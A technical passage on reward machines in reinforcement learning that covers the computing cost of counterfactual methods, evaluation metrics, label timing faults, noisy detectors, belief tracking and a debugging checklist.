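On the grids, a designer can predict the extra time CRM takes by counting the machine states across all the tasks the agent is learning, and the extra time HRM takes by counting the options. Based on the task descriptions, the four office machines have 12 non-terminal states and 13 useful options in total. CRM took 11 times as long as plain product learning there, and HRM took 13 times as long. The ten crafting machines have about 42 states and 52 options, and CRM took 38 times as long and HRM 48 times.

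A graphics processor can carry out many updates in parallel, so running time in water world increased by less than the number of updates did. The ten water world machines have about 77 non-terminal states, but CRM took only 7.5 times as long as plain product learning. With a single task, CRM took about 10% longer. On HalfCheetah there was no consistent slowdown, and HRM was faster than plain product learning on both tasks.

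These figures matter most when environment steps take little time to run. In the single-task office, plain product learning could take almost five times as many steps as CRM in the same computing time, so CRM would save time only if it needed less than about a fifth of the steps. On a physical robot, every step takes real time and wears out parts, so the number of steps usually matters more than computing time.

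### Choosing a metric

The size of HRM's disadvantage depends on the metric. If an optimal policy finishes a task in 100 steps and HRM takes 104, HRM gets 100/104 ≈ 0.96 of the optimal average reward per step. Its discounted return is γ⁴ of the optimum, which is 0.66 for γ = 0.9 and 0.41 for γ = 0.8.

Toro Icarte and colleagues measured discounted return in their 2018 paper and average reward per step in their 2022 paper, so scores from the two papers are not comparable. They changed because average reward is easier to interpret and does not depend on γ.

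A drawback of the newer metric is that it can rank policies differently from discounted return, which the agents train to maximise. Suppose one policy always finishes a task in 20 steps, while another takes 10 steps half the time and 40 steps otherwise. Over many episodes, the first earns 0.05 per step and the second 0.04, but with γ = 0.9 their discounted returns are 0.14 and 0.20. A learner that correctly chose the second policy would score only 0.8 of the first policy's average reward. This conflict is unlikely on a grid without randomness, since the shortest route is best by both measures.

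The right measure depends on the system's purpose. Average reward per step suits a robot that makes deliveries all day. If the robot has a deadline, the share of deliveries it makes on time is more informative.

### Limits of the 2022 evidence

With neural networks, CRM trained on larger batches than plain product learning. In the single-task water world experiment, the machine has three non-terminal states, so CRM trained on 96 stored steps at a time and plain product learning on 32. On the HalfCheetah chain, the batches were 500 and 100. CRM's replay buffer was also three times as large in water world, but it kept its default size on HalfCheetah. A larger buffer only makes room for the copies, but a larger batch can improve learning by itself, because it makes each update less noisy. Running plain product learning with the larger batches would show how much of CRM's lead comes from the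 copies. Batch size is unlikely to explain why plain product learning failed on the back-and-forth task, since it almost never found a reward to learn from there.

A similar question arises on the grids, where CRM makes several updates per step and the plain learner makes one. The comparison did not include a plain learner that also makes several updates per step by storing and replaying its past steps. Such a learner would need about as much computing time as CRM but would not use the machine's structure.

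The machines were also small. The largest, for three interleaved pairs of balls in water world, had 26 non-terminal states, and most had fewer than ten. Toro Icarte and colleagues wrote all of them by hand, so the experiments don't test how the methods perform with a machine that has a thousand states or one that contains mistakes.

Every label in the experiments was correct. The researchers call this unrealistic for many real problems and point out that if a detector sometimes fails, it is unclear which state the machine should move to. Later work, such as *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, deals with that case.

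### Tests by other groups

No other group seems to have repeated the whole comparison, but several have tested parts of it in new environments. The closest is the work of Olivieri and colleagues on parking and a robotic arm, because it also included plain DDPG on the product. CRM again outperformed plain DDPG, but it was still not sufficient for the harder parking tasks.

Other results are less favourable. QRM and HRM failed on most of the 16-room tasks of Jothimurugan and colleagues. In one office comparison by Trapasso and colleagues, QR-Max needed about 160,000 steps and the alternatives needed at least 1.4 million. Trapasso and colleagues also report that QR-MaxRM, which is given the machine, needed about 100 times fewer steps than the best published alternatives, and about 1,000 times fewer in one case. Its lower effective exploration threshold may explain part of the difference.

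*About Time* (2025) applies the idea behind CRM to time limits. Its timed reward machines have clocks as well as states, so a task can require the agent to do something within a certain time. After each real step, the program computes what would have happened with other clock readings and delays. The comparison varied only these and left the machine state unchanged, so the result does not depend on copying steps between states.

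The experiments used two small standard environments. In Taxi, the agent had to pick up a passenger, visit a green location and drive to the destination under several time constraints. In Frozen Lake, it had to reach three targets in order, move slowly and avoid holes. In both environments, the copied steps led to significantly higher returns and shorter episodes, whether the clocks counted in whole units or the program approximated continuous time.

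### Exact machine state and learned memory

A designer can give the agent a recurrent neural network instead of building a product. The network updates an internal state with each observation and learns from the reward what to store there. The designer then needs no labels or machine, but the agent has to learn which events matter.

A direct test would train two agents on the same observations and rewards, giving one the exact machine state and the other a recurrent network. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (August 2026) comes close to this. It describes each task with a reward machine, and in one environment the program reports the exact machine state at every step. But the policies receive only observations, so the results show how well networks remember on their own, not how much an exact state would improve them.

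The researchers tested five kinds of neural memory and a network without memory in three environments:

- In MysteryPath, the agent must follow an invisible path to a visible goal. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode.
- In MemoryS13, the agent sees an object near the start and must later choose the matching object at a junction. Guessing succeeds half the time.
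- In TinyReproduce, the agent sees ten symbols, each one of four kinds, and must repeat them in reverse order.

The table shows the success rate averaged over ten runs. The agent received a reward only for success in the first two environments and only at the end of the episode in the third. The second figure in each cell is the success rate with E3B, an exploration bonus that rewards the agent for observations unlike those earlier in the episode.

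| Memory | MysteryPath | MemoryS13 | TinyReproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| GRU | 0.14 / 0.18 | 0.50 / 0.92 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| LSTM | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.50 / 0.98 | 0.91 / 0.93 |
| RetNet | 0.16 / 0.56 | 0.49 / 0.91 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 / 0.63 | 0.76 / 0.97 | 0.33 / 0.31 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 / 0.34 | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.01 / 0.01 |

None of the five memories was best on every task. GRU and LSTM, the two oldest designs, did best at repeating symbols and worst at following the path with a bonus. A designer who relies on a learned memory therefore has to choose one that suits the task, and that choice can matter more than the reward.

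An exact machine state would help most directly in TinyReproduce, because it contains the symbols still to repeat and the agent could read off the next one. However, the machine must distinguish all 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. A table with a row for each would be impractical, although a network could take the ten symbols as separate inputs. An LSTM solved the task in 91% of episodes without the machine state.

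In MemoryS13, a machine with three states is enough to record whether the agent has seen the object and, if so, which of the two kinds it was. The agent would still have to go and look at the object. Looking seems to have been the harder part, because the bonus raised the success rates of GRU, LSTM and RetNet from no better than guessing to more than 90%.

The researchers also tested whether a simple classifier could identify the object from the internal states of trained networks. It could do so quite accurately for the GRU and LSTM agents that failed the task. This is only weak evidence that those agents remembered the object but did not use the information, because the classifier did at least as well on an untrained network and the researchers examined only two runs for each design.

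A product built in a partially observed environment may not give the agent the memory it needs, as MysteryPath illustrates. The agent earns 1 whenever it reaches the goal, so a machine with one non-terminal state reproduces the reward exactly. Adding that state to the observation would give the agent no information about the path. Plain product learning would therefore perform like the network without memory, which succeeded in 6% of episodes. To help, the machine would have to record which steps were safe, even though the reward does not depend on that record.

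On the same task, RetNet's success rate without any bonus rose from 0.16 to 0.75 when the agent earned 0.1 for each new step along the path. When the agent instead lost 1/128 for each step off the path, every design's success rate fell to zero. The penalty does not change the best policy, which avoids such steps anyway, but the agents learned to stay on cells they knew to be safe. Without a bonus, the agents the researchers examined never reached the goal in 20 million steps. A designer who adds small penalties to a machine's loops could cause the same problem.

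All these agents learned with PPO, an on-policy method, so the researchers could not simply have added CRM's copied steps. The environments have discrete actions. The comparison leaves out transformers, networks that can look back at all their earlier observations, though the researchers expect them to do very well on TinyReproduce.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) hides the automaton from the agent, which earns a reward of 1 at the end of an episode if the automaton finishes in an accepting state. The study then uses the known automaton state to check what the agent's memory has learned to track. This check is useful before replacing an automaton with a network, because an agent can earn rewards through a shortcut that does not follow the task's stages.

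*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) defines tasks, such as keeping a system stable within a time limit, as formulas about continuous signals over time. It compares a reward machine that has an explicit memory with two alternatives: a network that sees a fixed number of recent observations, and an LSTM with 256 units. Both alternatives receive a reward at every step that depends on how strongly the run satisfies the formula. The agents therefore differ in their rewards as well as their memories, so a difference in performance would not show which of the two caused it.

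### Replacing labels with guards

Symbolic reward machines read the environment state through guards instead of labels, which makes them a test of how much the labelling function matters. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (March 2026) reports that its methods outperform ordinary reinforcement learning and give the same results as existing reward machine methods.

This is expected for their first method, QSRM, because it is QRM with guards in place of labels. If the guards pick out the same events as the labels, the updates are the same, so the agent should need as many steps as it does with QRM.

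The second method, LSRM, is a harder test because it has to learn the machine as well as the policy. It works as follows:

1. Start with a machine that has one state and a loop.
2. Train with QSRM until the environment gives a reward that the machine did not predict.
3. Store that run as a counterexample, and use a constraint solver to find a machine that gives the right rewards on all stored runs. The solver first looks for a machine with one state and adds another whenever no such machine exists.
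4. Reset the Q-values and continue training with the new machine.

The designer can either supply a list of possible guards or let the solver construct them from templates. A typical template is a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each variable. In the researchers' running example, the agent must visit two offices on a 15 × 11 grid in order and then return to the start, earning rewards of 1, 2 and 10. They also define a continuous version, in which the solver must find the limits for each office.

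A machine that fits every stored run can still be wrong about new ones. Suppose the agent has earned a reward at x = 2.4 and none at x = 3.5. The solver could place the upper limit anywhere between them, and only a later run in that gap can correct it. Each correction resets the Q-values, so the agent may have to relearn stages of the task.

The researchers prove that LSRM eventually finds a machine that gives the same rewards as the true one if the designer supplies suitable guards and the agent observes every possible sequence of states infinitely often. The tabular version of QSRM converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions for Q-learning. The guarantee of an optimal policy does not carry over to the neural network versions, which the continuous environments require.

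## Faults in building a product and how to detect them

Most mistakes in building a product don't stop the program from running or the agent from training, and the resulting flat or noisy learning curve looks much like that of a hard task. Faults are easiest to find in a case with a known answer, such as the corridor, where the agent can reach eight non-terminal pairs and the start pair has a value of 0.590.

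### Labels that arrive one step late

A machine responds late if the program gives it the old state's label when the design calls for the new state's label. Even closely related papers can differ on this timing. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* and *RM-VLM* share three authors, and both start the label sequence with the start state's label. But when the agent chooses an action, the machine in the first paper has already read the current state's label, while the machine in *RM-VLM* has read only the labels up to the previous state.

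The table shows the machine state on arrival in each cell of the corridor's best run.

| Label used | 2 (start) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New state | u₀ | u₀ | u₁ | u₁ | u₁ | u₁ | t |
| Old state | u₀ | u₀ | u₀ | u₁ | u₁ | u₁ | u₁ |

Either convention works if the program uses it consistently, but the second delays the reward by one action. If episodes are limited to six steps, the agent reaches the office on its last move and the episode ends before the machine reads the label, so the agent never earns a reward. The same happens if the environment itself ends the episode at the office.

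A similar mistake is to update u before looking up the reward. If the delivery task repeats forever, a delivery moves the machine from u₁ to u₀. The program then looks up the reward for {office} in u₀, which is 0, so the agent gets no reward for any delivery.

To test for both errors, the designer can step the environment through the best run with fixed actions and print u and the reward after each move. The designer can fix them by computing the label after the environment's step and keeping the old u until both lookups are done.

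The start state's label needs a separate test that begins an episode on each labelled cell. If the program ignores the label of cell 0, an agent that starts there loses one move. If the program also produces labels only when the agent changes cells, the agent loses two moves because it has to leave cell 0 and come back, which lowers the value of the start from 0.729 to 0.590. The fix is to read the start state's label before the first action, as Shehab and colleagues do. One environment in *RM-VLM* avoids the problem by always starting the agent in an empty cell.

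### A policy that does not receive u

A wrapper may replace the reward but leave u out of the observation. No deterministic policy can then earn a reward in the corridor. In a larger task, the symptom is a success rate that stays low however long the agent trains.

The test is to give the trained policy the same environment state with each machine state in turn. In cell 2, the values of moving left and right should be about 0.59 and 0.48 in u₀, and 0.73 and 0.90 in u₁. If the outputs for u₀ and u₁ are identical, the machine state is probably not reaching the policy.

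A mistake in the replay buffer is harder to notice. If the program updates u before storing a step, it stores the new machine state with the old cell. Most steps don't change u, so they are stored correctly. But the program stores the step that fetches the coffee as a move from (1, u₁). It therefore never updates the value of moving left in (1, u₀), and no reward information reaches the first stage of the task. Printing the stored steps that change u reveals the error, and storing the old u fixes it.

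### Labels that need more than one transition

If the label {coffee} requires three steps in a row at the coffee machine, moving left into the wall in cell 0 produces it only sometimes. The designer can detect this fault by grouping recorded steps by (s, a, s′) and looking for groups with more than one label. With a simulator, this test should use the true labels, because detector errors also produce mixed groups.

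The repair is to move the counting into the reward machine, which here needs two extra states, for one and two steps of waiting.

*RM-VLM* addresses a harder version of this problem. It uses a language model to write the reward machine from a task description, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to supply the labels. In one environment, the agent picks up coloured boxes and balls, which then disappear. A single image cannot show that a pickup has just happened, so the researchers gave the vision-language model all the images from an episode and asked when each object disappeared. They told the model to count an object as picked up if the agent walked right up to it and the object never appeared again.

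Labels that depend on later images cannot guide an agent while it acts. The researchers therefore trained a small network to detect pickups from two consecutive images, and used it only on steps where the agent tried to pick something up. It found 98.8% of the pickups, and 99.1% of its detections were correct.

### Coffee that runs out

Suppose the corridor has only one cup of coffee, which disappears when the agent takes it, and the environment state is still the cell number. Entering cell 0 produces the label {coffee} the first time and no label after that. Plain product learning can handle this because u records whether the cup is still there.

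CRM replays each step in every machine state, so here it learns a false transition. When an agent that already has coffee moves from cell 1 back to cell 0, CRM copies the step to u₀, the state for an agent without coffee. In the copy, an agent without coffee enters cell 0 and finds none, which can never happen because the cup is always there until the agent takes it.

The false copies lower the estimated value of fetching coffee. Let x be the learned value of moving left from (1, u₀), which should be 0.656. In a false copy, the move leads to (0, u₀), where the best option seems to be to go back to cell 1 and try again, so the target is 0.9² · x. If half of all updates to this entry are false copies, the value settles where

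x = 0.5 · 0.656 + 0.5 · 0.81 · x,

which gives about 0.55. If nine out of ten are false, it falls to 0.24. The agent still goes left in the corridor, because it has no other way to earn a reward. But if another option were worth 0.6, it would wrongly choose that one.

The designer can detect the fault by comparing the next states and labels that follow each (s, a) in different machine states. In the corridor, entering cell 0 once in each machine state is enough. If movement is random, the comparison needs many samples and a statistical test.

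The smallest fix is to stop copying steps from u₁ to u₀ when they end in cell 0. All other copies remain valid, including those from early visits to the office, which are the main benefit of CRM here. This is a narrower version of Corazza and colleagues' rule, which copies steps only between automaton states with the same dynamics.

### Environment states that already record progress

The designer could instead define the environment state as the cell number and whether the cup is still there. The dynamics would then no longer depend on u, so CRM would stop producing false transitions. However, all its counterfactual copies would describe impossible situations.

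With five cells, two cup states and two machine states, there are 20 non-terminal combinations. The agent can reach only eight of them, because the cup is present exactly when the machine is in u₀. If the agent walks to the office without coffee, CRM learns that moving right from cell 3 would earn 1 with the machine in u₁ and the cup still present. But the cup is gone once the agent has coffee, so the agent never uses that table entry.

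CRM then learns no faster than plain product learning but makes twice as many updates. In a table, the updates for unreachable combinations do no harm, because reachable combinations lead only to other reachable ones. In a neural network, they take up part of each training batch and can affect the estimates for reachable combinations.

The designer can test for this by recording which machine states occur with each environment state. If each environment state only ever occurs with one machine state u, the policy doesn't need u, although the program still needs the machine to compute the reward. The designer can then use plain Q-learning on the environment state. To keep the benefit of CRM, the designer can instead take the cup back out of the state and filter out the false copies.

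In an experiment in *RM-VLM*, making progress visible improved a vision-language model's estimates of it. The model saw shuffled images of an agent that had to reach a triangle and then a circle, and estimated the progress in each. The rank correlation between its estimates and the true order was 0.54, and rose to 0.88 when the environment coloured visited objects yellow.

### What one wrong label can do

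If a detector has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, a 100-step episode has no errors with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. An error has a lasting effect if it puts the machine in the wrong state and no later label returns it to the correct one.

If the detector misses the coffee in cell 0, the machine stays in u₀. The agent can move into the wall and get a second reading, so the error usually delays it by one step. A false detection is worse because the machine has no arrow from u₁ back to u₀. The agent then walks to the office without coffee, and if the machine also supplies the reward, the program records a success. With a 1% rate of false detections, an agent that moves at random has about a 10% chance of getting one before it reaches the real coffee. A missed detection is also permanent if the cup disappears when the agent takes it.

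A typical symptom is that the machine records more successes than an observer would. The designer can measure the problem by labeling some episodes by hand and counting how often the tracked machine state u is wrong.

The detector's accuracy is a poor substitute for this test when events are rare. In an example from *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, coffee is in 2 of 108 cells, and the sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not coffee is present. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that coffee is there is only 65%. In a robot environment in *RM-VLM*, the label for a fully open window was correct in 59% of images, while always answering "not open" would have been correct in 64%.

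### Tracking a belief over machine states

The usual repair is to store a probability for each machine state, called a belief, and give the policy these probabilities instead of u. After each step, the program goes through every combination of machine state and possible true label, and adds its probability to the machine state it leads to. In the example above, if the agent is almost certain that it is in u₀ and then detects coffee once, its belief in u₁ becomes 0.65.

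This calculation treats every reading as new evidence. If the agent stays where it is and gets the same reading twice more, its belief in u₁ rises to 0.88 and then 0.96. These values are too high if the sensor makes the same mistake every time it reads the same place. The researchers say this had little effect in their experiments. They point to a known remedy, a recurrent network that learns how errors are related over time, but training it requires correct labels.

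Prob-IRM also learns the machine. It samples label sequences that could have produced the noisy readings, then searches for a simple machine that fits the more likely ones. The main tests added noise only to the sensors for the first item or items the agent needed. The noise level was set by a "confidence", the probability that a detection is correct. With coffee in 2 of 108 cells, a confidence of 0.8 requires a sensor that errs on only about 0.5% of steps.

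At a confidence of 0.9, Prob-IRM consistently solved all three office tasks. At 0.8, it did worse on the task of visiting four locations in order, which the researchers attribute to one difficult seed. An earlier method, which treated the readings as correct when learning machines, did well on these tasks without noise but much worse with it.

Longer tasks were harder when all sensors were noisy. At a confidence of 0.8, agents performed well on sequences of up to three locations, began to do worse at four, and did much worse at five. Runs that reach the goal without a sensor error become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer, so agents have fewer of them to learn from.

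When labels are noisy, agents can do better with a learned machine than with the correct hand-written one. This happened in the coffee task when all the sensors were noisy. The program ended an episode once its belief in the terminal states reached one half. With the correct machine, small probabilities of having already finished added up over the episode, so this belief grew faster than it did with the learned machine.

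### Using knowledge of the task to correct labels

*RM-VLM* improves the belief by including how likely each true label is in each machine state. In the paper's example, every object has a colour and a shape. If the detector reports "red" but no shape, the program's belief that the agent has not reached a red object is 0.94. If the detector reports both "red" and "circle", the belief that the agent has reached a red object is 0.84.

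The researchers tested this on an 8 × 8 grid where the agent had to visit six objects, with red before blue and blue before green. They flipped each of five labels with a fixed probability. The table shows success rates averaged over five runs.

| Flip rate | Episodes in which simple tracking gets u wrong | Simple tracking | Belief from labels alone | Belief with task knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
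| 0 | 0% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 2% | 46% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 75% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

At flip rates of 0.5% and 2%, the success rate with simple tracking almost equals the share of episodes in which u stays correct, so a wrong u usually meant failure. Many wrong labels did not make u wrong, though. At a 2% flip rate, even a 25-step episode has a 92% chance of at least one wrong label, but u was wrong in only 46% of episodes.

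Without task knowledge, the belief spread over too many machine states and did worse than simple tracking on this task. On a second task, which required avoiding triangles, it did better than simple tracking at flip rates of 2% and 5%.

The program also needs an estimate of the detector's error rates, which the researchers got from labelled runs. Assuming half the true rate did not reduce success. Assuming twice the true rate reduced success only slightly at an error rate of 2%, but at 5% it reduced the success rate from 0.52 to zero. A low estimate therefore seems safer than a high one when the error rate is uncertain, although the researchers tested this on only one task.

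With real labels from the vision-language model, the benefit of using the full belief depended on label quality. On the grid, 99.6% of the labels were correct and simple tracking was good enough. In the robot environment, the success rate for opening a drawer and a window rose from 0.59 with simple tracking to 0.98 with the full belief, the same as with perfect labels. For closing and locking both, it rose from 0.16 to 0.53, but was 0.97 with perfect labels.

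In the robot environment, the belief method also had more detailed machines, with extra states for steps such as unlocking the drawer, so its gain there doesn't come from the belief calculation alone. The learning algorithm also mattered, since a different one reached 0.92 on the closing and locking task with the same noisy labels.

### Tampering with labels

An attacker can cause the same faults on purpose. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 master's thesis, claims to be the first security analysis of agents that use reward machines. It proposes attacks that make a well-trained agent perform worse by interfering with its view of events. A false {coffee} label is enough to send the agent to the office before it has the coffee, so an attacker who can alter the labels doesn't have to change the policy or the environment.

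A belief about the automaton's state that is based on the detector's average error rates is not designed to handle an attacker, who can choose the moment when an error does the most damage. A designer can test for this weakness by removing or inserting one label at each point of a successful run and checking whether the agent still finishes the task. Possible repairs are to restrict access to the detector and to confirm important events with a second sensor.

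### A correct product for the wrong task

All the tests so far can pass even when the machine describes the wrong task. The equivalence between the product and the original problem doesn't expose this error, because Toro Icarte and colleagues take the reward from the machine in both. The agent learns to maximise that reward even if it doesn't match the task the designer intended.

Suppose the agent has coffee and can reach the office in four steps by crossing a decoration or in eight by going around it. The designer wants the decoration to survive but forgets to include the automaton transition that ends the episode when the decoration breaks. With γ = 0.9, the short route is worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 and the detour 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. The agent learns to walk over the decoration, and its high return suggests that training went well. With the missing transition added, the short route would be worth 0 and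 the agent would take the detour.

A test for this fault has to be based on the task description rather than the machine. Someone who has not seen the machine can write down the sequence "coffee, decoration, office" and its correct reward, 0. The test then reveals the fault because the machine gives a reward of 1.

Programs that learn machines can also leave out conditions. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* describes a building where the agent can reach the office only by passing the coffee. Prob-IRM would learn a machine that rewards reaching the office but doesn't require coffee. This machine fits every run in that building but would reward the wrong behaviour if someone opened a second door. Developers can fix this by adding sequences that cannot occur in the training environment, such as reaching the office without coffee, and marking them as failures.

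*RM-VLM* tested machines written by a language model by comparing them with expert-written ones, a method that can't reveal an error both machines share. It counted two machines as equivalent if they had the same minimal label sequences for completing the task, up to a length of 15. When the model also chose the events, 114 of 120 machines passed, and the other six were malformed, some because they had two possible next states for the same label. With the events given, the model made no mistakes when it wrote a separate machine for each independent subtask. But when it had to write one machine for the whole task, it failed all 30 attempts at three robot tasks that could be completed in several orders.

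### A checklist

The following checks go from cheap to expensive, and each relies on the ones before it.

1. **Replay hand-written traces.** Write the expected machine state and reward for every step before looking at the machine. Include a success, a wrong order, a forbidden event and a start on a labelled cell. Also check that each machine state has exactly one next state for every label that can occur. Then run the same traces through the environment with fixed actions to test the timing.
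2. **List the reachable pairs.** Start from the initial pair and try every action. The corridor should give eight non-terminal pairs and (4, t). If (0, u₀) or (4, u₁) appears, the labels are probably late. If no successful terminal pair appears, the agent cannot complete the task. Check too whether the same step can produce different labels, and whether the environment state alone already determines u.
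3. **Solve a small map exactly.** Use value iteration on the reachable pairs and compare the result with a route worked out by hand. In the corridor, the start pair should be worth 0.590, and late labels reduce this to 0.531. A value higher than the best legitimate route allows suggests that the machine omits a condition. Watch the optimal policy run as well, because a forbidden shortcut is often easier to see than to calculate.
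4. **Compare the learner with that solution.** Begin with plain product learning in a table and correct labels, and compare values only for pairs that the agent visits often. Then add CRM, the neural network and the real detector, one at a time. If plain product learning finds the right values and CRM does not, look for false copies. If the results get worse only with the real detector, measure how often u is wrong before changing the learning algorithm.
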